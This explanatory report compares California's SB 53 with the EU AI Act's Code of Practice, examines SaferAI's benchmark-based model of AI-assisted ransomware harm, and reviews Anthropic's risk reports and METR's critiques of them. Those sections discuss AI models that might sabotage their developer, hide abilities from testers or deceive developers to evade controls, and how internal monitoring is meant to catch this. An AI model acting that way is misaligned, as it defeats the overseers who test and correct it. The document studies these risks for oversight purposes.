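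The report does not have to include a hash, a parent model, the training data, the compute total or any test settings. A developer may publish it as part of a system card, and the largest companies' cards already contain far more than the law requires.

The safety framework is a separate document that a large developer must write, publish and follow. It must explain, among other things, how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies and how it uses third parties. Under the law, the developer sets its own thresholds for danger. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

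Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law.

### Redaction, false statements and penalties

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

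This retention rule covers only what the developer redacts. A summary can omit a test's settings, questions and transcripts without redacting them, and SB 53 then does not require the developer to keep them. A company could delete its transcripts after publishing its summary without breaking this rule, even though Anthropic found its January 2026 intrusion in old transcripts of this kind.

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are also prohibited from making such statements about whether they follow their framework. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose lab L writes that it ran a dangerous-capability test on model M without internet access, but the machines turn out to have been connected. Even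 if L sincerely believed what it wrote, the statement is exempt only if it was also reasonable. The saved result of a connection test would be good evidence that it was.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalties apply to a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own framework. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers, so one that published no transparency report would break the law without risking this penalty.

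### The European documentation form

The AI Act requires more detail, but most of it is confidential. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation that regulators can request, and information for companies that build the model into their own products. The provider must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, unless the model poses systemic risk.

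artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. For every model, these include the architecture, main design choices, origin and selection of the training data, compute, training time and energy consumption. For a model with systemic risk, the provider also describes in detail any adversarial testing and the model's evaluations, including their results, criteria and metrics.

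Annex XI does not specify how precise the numbers must be. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, supplies this in its Model Documentation Form. The form gives different amounts of detail to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models), to national authorities and to companies that build on the model:

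| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent models, if any | Names and versions | Names and versions | Names and versions |
| Evidence of authenticity, where available | Hash of the files, or the service's web address | Same | None |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Types of data source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
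| How the developer obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Training time | Calendar days and chip-days | Range | No |

The companies in the last column should receive their information without asking for it, though they have to request any extra details they need. The AI Office and national authorities must request theirs, giving a legal basis and a purpose, and must keep it confidential. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing some of the information but does not require them to.

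If Meta had filled in the form for Llama 405B, the AI Office would have seen 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and a national authority only 10²⁵. The AI Office could also have used the compute total and the chip-days to estimate what share of their peak speed the chips achieved. Llama's 30.84 million chip-hours equal 1.285 million chip-days, which gives about 35%. But the form allows rounding to one significant figure, and 1 million chip-days gives about 44%. Both values are plausible, so a fairly large error in the declared compute or chip-days could go unnoticed.

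The field for parent models could have shown that Cursor's Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, if Cursor counted as the provider of a new general-purpose model and Moonshot had already placed Kimi K2.5 on the EU market. Cursor's ordinary users would still not have seen the entry. The Code requires a company that modifies a model to document only the modification, so an assessor would have to get the rest of the documentation from the original developer.

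Developers who use the form must keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model went on the market. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025), a set of templates for other parts of the AI Act, argues that each version should be an unchangeable record so that people can reconstruct past results. The European rule preserves the old text, which Anthropic's public changelogs do not, but only regulators can request that text.

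### The confidential Model Report

The form has no field for test results. For models with systemic risk, developers report these in the Safety and Security Model Report, described in the Code's safety and security chapter. Signatories commit to giving the AI Office access to this report by the time they place a model on the market. They may redact only what national security laws require. If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version giving its reasons for going ahead with the release.

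The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. For each evaluation, the developer explains the tasks, the scoring and the methods it used to bring out the model's best performance. Where applicable, it compares the scores with human baselines and across model versions and settings. It must also explain why it considers the risks acceptable, what safety margin it used and which foreseeable conditions would undermine the argument. These requirements overlap heavily with STREAM, including its "falsification" conditions.

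The developer must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples are enough to expose a fault that affects nearly every answer, such as the empty responses that HELM published for Pythia-6.9B, but they usually miss rare ones. If 10% of the transcripts have a fault, the chance that at least one of the five shows it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. For the six affected runs among the 141,006 that Anthropic first reviewed, the chance would have been about 0.02%. The Code also requires the developer to include any transcript it already knows is important, even if the random draw does not select it.

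Signatories have to update a Model Report when its argument no longer holds. The Code's examples of reasons to update include serious incidents and near misses involving the model or a similar one. Signatories also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and include a changelog with a version number and date. SB 53 has no equivalent duty to revise a transparency report unless the developer releases a substantially modified model.

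The two systems also have different rules for reporting incidents. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers deaths and injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The break-ins during Anthropic's cyber tests probably did not qualify, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Under the European Code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is killed or injured. The break-ins come much closer to meeting this definition, though it is debatable whether they were "serious".

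Signatories also commit to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. They promise not to train on the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission, a restriction the Gemini pilot tried to enforce with an enclave. Under the Code, a developer can normally delay an evaluator's findings for at most 30 business days.

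### One test result under both systems

Suppose that L is a large frontier developer that has signed the Code, and that model M is above both compute thresholds. M scored 52% on L's private virology test, compared with 66% for human experts. L concluded that M could not match an expert at troubleshooting.

| | SB 53 | European Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Published | A summary of L's risk assessment and its results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement | At most a summary |
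| Sent to an authority | Nothing about this test, unless L also used it to assess risks from internal use | The 52% and the experts' 66%, the method and scoring, five or more random questions and answers, and L's argument that the risk is acceptable |
| Available on request | SB 53 has no routine procedure for this | More samples and the technical documentation |
| Left in L's files | The questions, settings and full logs | Most of the logs, unless the AI Office asks for them |

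SB 53 does not define "summary", so one sentence stating that M scored below the expert baseline and that L judged the biological risk to be low might be enough. A reader of that sentence could not tell whether the test had enough questions to support L's conclusion. The AI Office could check this, and could also read some of the questions to see whether they tested laboratory skills or only memory.

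The public may not learn much more in Europe than in California. According to Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Code commits developers to publishing a summary of their safety framework, and that summary need not include the 52%. An independent researcher therefore still depends on what L volunteers in its system card, but can reasonably give that card a little more weight if L knows that a regulator holds the detailed version and could notice a contradiction.

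### Filing a report is not approval

Neither California nor the EU requires an official to approve a model's documents before its release. In California, a developer publishes its report and releases the model. Under SB 53, a developer who includes the required information in a system card "shall be deemed in compliance" with the duty to publish it, but this is not a finding that the information is correct or the model safe. In the EU, the AI Office receives the Model Report by the release date or slightly later, and the Code does not require the developer to wait for the office's opinion. A company that advertised its model as "approved under SB 53" or "certified by the AI Office" on the basis of these filings would be misleading its customers.

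The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, offers a greater legal advantage. Article 53 gives a company that complies with such a standard a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators start by assuming it has met the duties the standard covers.

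The legal text lets providers "rely on" a code until a harmonised standard appears, but it grants the presumption of conformity only for following the standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that the Code's signatories also benefit from the presumption, which the text does not support. The Code's own statement of objectives says that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The difference may matter little in practice while the AI Office is on good terms with the signatories, but in a dispute a company could not defend itself simply by proving that it had followed the Code.

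The Commission's page lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta and Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. The Act still applies to companies that haven't signed if they offer their models in the EU, but they have to persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

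The documentation duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 and can now request information, obtain access to models and order recalls (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in August 2027 (Hill, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

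Article 101 of the Act sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, far more than California could recover for a few violations.

### The first year in California

The main public allegation of a breach of SB 53 concerns OpenAI. In May 2026 the company published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document the law requires. The framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI is supposed to place the model in one of three tiers for each risk. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, looked for these tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra and found none. It alleges at least three violations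 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI says the newer framework explains how its existing practices fit particular legal requirements.

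This is a reasonable answer for the risks that both documents cover. For example, OpenAI published a cyber rating of "Critical" for Astra, the highest level of the older framework. The answer is much weaker for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and to publish summaries of the assessments they make under them. If OpenAI assessed loss of control, it should have published a summary, and if it didn't assess it, it appears to have broken its own commitment. Outsiders can't tell which happened, and no court has ruled on the allegation. If a court found three violations, the penalty would be at most $3 million.

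In August, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

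These are allegations, and they concern much more than missing documents. SB 53 prohibits some misleading safety claims, but a case about such claims could instead rest on California's older laws against deceptive business practices. The case could also reveal internal records that developers do not have to include in their transparency reports.

### "Trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the fullest defence of California's approach. It starts from the premise that governments may fix bad rules in place if they regulate too early, but serious harm may come first if they wait for better evidence. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the law has them design their own safety practices and disclose the reasoning, while government bodies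 check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

Since working on the report, one member of the writing group has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. Readers should know about these moves because the law regulates both companies and the office receives their reports, though the moves do not refute the argument.

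The advocacy group ARI had made the main objection a year earlier in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), writing that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The allegation against OpenAI fits this prediction well. A non-profit found a missing section by comparing two sets of public documents, but it could not have found a false score that way.

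The text of SB 53 supports ARI on this point. It lets officials receive reports and sue, but gives them no routine power to inspect a developer's logs, test its models or send in an auditor. The Attorney General can demand records in an investigation, as he did from OpenAI, but he first needs a reason to investigate. The AI Office is better placed because it receives evaluation details and samples before anyone suspects a problem and can now ask for access to the model. It still needs enough skilled staff to use that information and access.

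Ziosi and colleagues accept part of the objection, writing that California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether the law is worth having before then. There is a good case that it is, because the published framework gave the Midas Project something to hold OpenAI to. But a transparency report on its own is better evidence of what a developer was willing to state at the risk of a penalty than of what its tests found.

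Employees can sometimes supply what the documents omit. SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside that group who noticed that a published score came from the wrong model would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Late amendments narrowed the eligible group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

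An earlier version of the bill would also have required annual outside audits of whether developers were following their own safety rules, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits, but large developers must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none can comply by saying so.

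## A cyber risk model that takes benchmark scores as input

Developers and regulators both have to judge harm from test results. Companies usually do this in words. If a score passes a set level, the company adds safeguards, but it does not estimate how much harm the AI model would do with or without them. The research organisation SaferAI has tried to estimate, in dollars, the harm from the use of AI in cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies a method described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025).

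The hardest step is turning a score into a probability. An AI model that scores 60% on a set of hacking puzzles has solved 60% of them, but its chance of breaking into a company could be much higher or lower. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) therefore recommends calling such a figure an "empirical rate" or "observed frequency" instead of a probability. SaferAI's pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), found no cybersecurity benchmark that linked particular scores to concrete threats, so experts had to supply the link.

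### Scenarios and baseline

Murray and colleagues built a risk model for each of nine attack scenarios, ranging from an amateur redirecting invoice payments to a leading state stealing missile designs. They studied one scenario most closely, a ransomware attack by a criminal group of about ten people on a firm with 75 to 250 employees. The group breaks in through a flaw in a public web application, copies the firm's data, encrypts the originals and demands payment.

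The yearly harm in each scenario is

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

The probability is itself the product of the chances of success at several steps, such as getting in, gaining administrator rights and moving to other machines. The researchers took these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, and assumed that an attack fails if any step fails.

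They first estimated every factor for attackers who make no significant use of AI. For the ransomware scenario, the result was

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The data behind this baseline are limited because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. For example, the $0.8 million includes an expected ransom of $165,000, which assumes that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. The security company Sophos had reported an "average" payment of $106,000 for firms of this size. The researchers treated that figure as a median and multiplied it by an earlier ratio of mean to median. If it was already a mean, the expected ransom would be about $32,000 and the yearly harm about $87 million. Readers can check this only because Murray and colleagues published their calculations.

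### The two benchmarks

The researchers considered more than 20 benchmarks and chose two, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag tasks, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. In BountyBench, an AI agent has to detect, exploit or patch real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

Scores on BountyBench's three kinds of task differ greatly. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) reports that OpenAI's agent Codex CLI scored 90% at patching and 32.5% at exploiting. SaferAI used detection, the hardest of the three. The best detection result it knew of was 12.5%, from Codex CLI with the model o3. A record that named only the benchmark, and not the kind of task, would therefore be of little use.

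Each factor in the risk model depends on one of the two benchmarks. The model uses BountyBench to estimate the chance that an attacker gets in, which is a reasonable match. It uses Cybench to estimate the size of the ransom, although the researchers acknowledge that ransom payments probably have little to do with either benchmark.

### What the experts estimated

The experts estimated the value of each factor, assuming that a particular task was the hardest an AI model could solve and that the attackers had full access to that model. Murray and colleagues define "solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten on that task and on all easier ones.

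SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked only on the ransomware scenario, which has ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, so a full set was 50 estimates per person. For each estimate, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their differences in an online workshop, and all gave a second set of estimates. The process cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, according to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*.

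The experts' reasons are at least as informative as their numbers. Some argued that the main obstacle for a would-be ransomware criminal is getting accepted by an established gang, and AI doesn't help much with that. One gang asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Many experts found it hard to tell from a hacking benchmark whether AI would improve ransom negotiations.

Some of the experts' answers look like mistakes that a published average would hide. One expert gave a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every task.

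For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the experts, answering as five invented specialists. One human expert reviewed the results for implausible values. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a separate study of this approach, argues that AI estimates are cheap enough to use widely and come with reasoning that people can inspect.

SaferAI compared Claude's estimates with those of human experts on the ransomware scenario. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the two estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The comparison can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

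### From a score to the hardest task

Real AI models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, so the researchers needed a rule for converting their results. Codex CLI with o3 detected five BountyBench flaws, which were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in SaferAI's ranking of 47 from easiest to hardest. These numbers add up to 113. The researchers then counted up from the easiest task for as long as the sum stayed within 113:

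1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105.

The risk model therefore treats the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The agent actually failed 12 of those 14 and solved three much harder ones. One more success on task 23 or above would have moved it to the next level.

Murray and colleagues call the rule imperfect, but they publish it in enough detail for outsiders to find a likely error. The human experts had not given estimates for task 14, so the researchers used the hardest task below it that the experts had seen. They chose a flaw in the program LibreChat and gave its rank as 13, but their table of tasks ranks the LibreChat flaw that the experts saw at 16. If the table is right, the rule should have selected task 3, and the human-based estimate for late-2025 AI is based on a more capable agent than it should be.

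### Results

A simulation combines the estimates by picking one expert at random, drawing a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplying the values. The ransomware results below come from 100,000 repetitions of these steps with Claude's five invented experts.

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
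| Able to solve the hardest tasks SaferAI selected from both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.91 billion |

The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom, and the two ranges mostly overlap. The $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, while the no-AI baseline of $102 million is a simple product of best guesses. The two figures aren't comparable, so their closeness doesn't show that AI made no difference.

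In seven of the nine scenarios, average harm was higher with late-2025 AI than without it, and amateur phishing had the largest relative increase. Average harm fell in the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large firms. Claude reasoned that these AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. It also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average further. Part of the fall therefore comes from how Claude expresses uncertainty, which someone who read only the headline result might mistake for evidence that AI protects large firms.

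The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think comparisons between scenarios are more useful, although the two odd results suggest caution there too.

### An invented example

Suppose that attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, that each success costs the victim $500,000, and that experts put the probability of success at 0.02 + 0.10 × score. Lab L reports that model M scored 0.60 on the benchmark. The estimated yearly harm is

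1,000 × (0.02 + 0.10 × 0.60) × $500,000 = $40 million.

An outsider reruns the benchmark and gets 0.48, which lowers the estimate to $34 million. The two scores may be consistent. If the benchmark has 40 tasks, the 95% margin of error on L's score of 0.60 is about 0.15, so that score is compatible with estimates from about $32 million to $48 million.

The 0.10 is the experts' judgement of how much the score matters, and changing it has a larger effect:

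| Probability of success | Harm at a score of 0.48 | Harm at a score of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 + 0.05 × score | $22 million | $25 million |
| 0.02 + 0.10 × score | $34 million | $40 million |
| 0.02 + 0.20 × score | $58 million | $70 million |

The rerun changed the estimate by $6 million. Halving the 0.10 lowers the estimate by $15 million, and doubling it raises the estimate by $30 million. SaferAI's human experts and Claude disagreed by much more than a factor of two on some quantities. An assessor who has time to check only one input should therefore usually check the mapping rather than the score.

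### What someone would need to rerun the estimate

| Item | What SaferAI has published |
|---|---|
| Benchmark version and type of task | The names, the ranked task lists and the choice of detection tasks |
| AI model and tools | The models' names, and the agent software for BountyBench |
| Score and sampling error | The scores, without margins of error |
| Baseline | The full working for one scenario |
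| Experts' questions | The standard wording and the procedure |
| Experts' answers | A summary of their reasons and charts of the results, but not each person's numbers |
| Mapping from score to probability | The rule from score to task; Claude's combined estimates at two levels of one scenario; charts of other levels |
| AI estimator | The model, settings, prompts and code |
| Simulation | The formulas and number of draws, but no random seed |

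This is more than most benchmark records contain, since they often lack even basic settings. SaferAI has also promised to release all nine risk models in full.

The missing individual answers matter much more than the missing seed. The simulation draws all its values from one expert at a time, so nobody can reproduce it from averages, whereas 100,000 draws give nearly the same result with any seed. SaferAI could publish the experts' answers under labels such as "Expert 4" without naming anyone.

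Claude's individual answers are also worth saving. SaferAI ran it at a temperature of 1.0, so its estimates vary somewhat between runs, and nobody will be able to repeat the exercise once Anthropic withdraws that version.

The scores are less clear than the table suggests. The cyber paper gives three scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Cybench, which are 60%, 55% and 48%. The 55% comes from Anthropic's system card and covers 37 tasks. The researchers got 48% by assuming that the model would have failed the five tasks Anthropic didn't run. They do not explain the 60%. The paper also puts the number of vulnerabilities in BountyBench at 40 in one part and 47 in another. The BountyBench result comes from a test that allowed three attempts per task, while the experts estimated the effects of an AI model that almost always succeeds.

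### Are benchmarks good enough proxies?

In the comments on SaferAI's post, Fabien argued that benchmark scores provide little evidence about risk, and gave Claude Mythos Preview as an example. Fabien would show experts everything known about an AI model and ask them directly how much damage it is likely to do in a year. Multiplying narrow estimates can miss effects that change the answer completely. For example, there may be far more attacks if they become very profitable, but defenders also spend more as losses grow, and AI helps them find flaws in their own software.

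SaferAI's modellers agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably their main limitation, and said they were adding other evidence, such as tests on simulated networks, transcripts and incident reports. They also accepted that their risk models handle changing behaviour badly. But they defended the narrow questions, which their experts had found easier to reason about. Several studies from 1988 to 1996 also suggest that breaking a question into parts produces better estimates, though the modellers acknowledged that these studies might not apply to their work. Experts who answer one broad question may each imagine a different attack. Separate factors also show where the risk comes from, which helps defenders decide what to fix first.

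Fabien replied that if experts agree on the narrow questions but disagree about the total, they really disagree about how to combine the parts, and the organisers have made that choice for them. This is a strong objection, because SaferAI's ranges include the experts' uncertainty about each factor but not the possibility that the formula omits something important. A direct estimate of the total might well be more accurate, and SaferAI hopes to compare the two approaches. However, the detailed version is easier to audit, as the LibreChat error shows.

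SaferAI responds to the general worry that the numbers are too uncertain by pointing to the history of nuclear safety. In 1975, the US nuclear regulator published WASH-1400, the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked the study, and the regulator partly rejected it in 1979. But it had found that seemingly minor events contributed most to the risk, and the Three Mile Island accident later followed that pattern.

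SaferAI's risk models have not yet been tested against real events in this way. In the most direct check so far, the team tested a reviewer by secretly altering 3 of 12 baseline probabilities and the reasons for them. He objected to all three, which is good evidence that he was paying attention, but he could have made the same mistakes as the team elsewhere.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models malicious programs similar to WannaCry and NotPetya. It notes that few published risk models explain how AI's cyber abilities might cause harm. GovAI considers all its estimates highly uncertain, partly because its sample of experts was small.

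### When a benchmark stops working

A benchmark is saturated when the best AI models score close to 100%. In the invented example, a perfect score gives an estimate of $60 million, so if M and a later model that is far better at hacking both score 100%, they get the same estimate. SaferAI avoided saturated benchmarks for this reason, but its own scale ends at task 38 of 42 on Cybench and task 47 of 47 on BountyBench, and the estimate is the same for any AI model beyond that point. Cybench scores had already risen quickly, from 12.5% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025.

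The estimate can also be too high. If a developer has trained on the benchmark's tasks, the formula converts the inflated score into dollars.

If the modellers switch to a harder benchmark, they have to question the experts again, because the old answers were about particular tasks and a score of 0.60 on the new benchmark can't go into the old formula. The risk estimate may also jump after the switch, and readers would not know whether the risk or the scale had changed. Running one AI model through both versions and publishing both estimates would show how much of the jump comes from the scale.

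A different problem arises when testers stop using a benchmark, because the newest AI models then have no score on it. SaferAI faced a mild form of this in 2025, when BountyBench's public leaderboard had no results for newer models. The researchers instead used a score from the benchmark's original paper and warned that they were probably underestimating the current risk.

Dates help readers notice all of these problems. A record should give the dates of the score, the experts' answers and the baseline data, and state how close the best current models are to the top of the scale. The date of the experts' answers matters partly because experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns.

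Baseline data can age just as quickly. Sophos reported that the average ransom payment fell from $2 million to $1 million in one year. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, adds that capabilities considered advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice.

SaferAI dates its "state of the art" to October 2025, so a reader in December 2026 can tell that the $103 million estimate applies to AI models that developers have since replaced, not to current ones.

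Dates also allow the forecasts to be tested. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts that when AI saturates BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out many more attacks, enough for firms that track cybercrime to notice. If someone records when AI saturates the benchmark, later attack figures will be evidence for or against the risk model. The evidence will be messy because attackers, defences and AI all change at once, but if the predicted increase doesn't appear, that would be a good reason to revise the experts' estimates.

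## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Anthropic rates the danger from its models in words such as "low" and "very low", and defends the ratings in long written arguments called risk reports. The first was a pilot in October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined whether the company's models might act against its wishes in ways that led to catastrophe, and judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". They published it with two reviews, one by colleagues at Anthropic and one by METR. Anthropic's safety rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now have a chapter on risk reports, with sections on redaction and outside review.

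### From system card to risk report

A system card usually describes one model at its release, while a risk report covers all the company's relevant models up to a certain date and the safeguards around them. It also gives a reasoned judgement about catastrophic harm. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and has a coverage date of 15 July. It covers three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons.

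The most capable model it covers is one Anthropic calls "Model 2" and used only internally. Anthropic rated it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Someone who read only the cards of released models could easily have missed it.

Risk reports can also disclose the company's operational failures, which have no obvious place in a model's card. In August, Anthropic revealed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

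The argument about misalignment has eight main claims. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models probably don't have strong abilities that they hide from testers, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. For the claim about unknown misalignment, it draws on four kinds of evidence:

- its experience with earlier models;
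- experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial;
- the training processes behind the models in question;
- its alignment assessment, the kind of behavioural testing that also appears in its system cards.

The claims about safeguards depend largely on internal monitoring, in which automated systems scan records of what the models did inside the company. Other measures, such as isolated test environments and code review, are meant to stop harmful actions before they take effect.

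In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, using the report, the model's system card, outside research and its own tests (METR, 2026). Anthropic also gave METR five passages missing from the public version of the report.

### The October review

In the August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of that rating on 20 October. The reviewers call it "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

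METR's reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk rating. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they are right, the redactions made the monitoring look better than it was.

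The disagreement about the reasons for the rating could soon matter more than the agreement on the rating itself. In this invented example, a developer and a reviewer reach the same estimate for today's model for different reasons. Each probability applies only if the conditions in the rows above it hold.

| | Developer, today's model | Reviewer, today's model | Developer, more capable model | Reviewer, more capable model |
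|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is severely misaligned | 5% | 25% | 5% | 25% |
| It is capable of causing a catastrophe | 10% | 0.4% | 80% | 80% |
| The safeguards fail to stop it | 10% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| All three | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.4% | 10% |

The developer and the reviewer would both call today's risk low. Once the model is capable enough, the reviewer's estimate is 25 times the developer's, even though neither has changed their mind about alignment or safeguards. A reader who remembered only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not expect this gap.

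### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's reason for agreeing holds only while the models' capabilities remain limited, so it matters how quickly they are improving. The August report partly addressed this in its section on automated research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". An outsider can't trace this claim very far back toward the data.

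| Where to look | What it contains | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Public risk report | "Not yet by a factor of 2" | Everyone |
| Internal risk report | A central estimate just below 2 | Anthropic and METR |
| System card for Opus 5.5 | An estimate of at least 1.5 | Everyone |
| Evaluation | An index that combines benchmark scores | Everyone can see METR's estimates |
| Underlying data | Scores of internal models, training compute, forecasts, staff interviews | Anthropic and METR, apart from what METR could publish |

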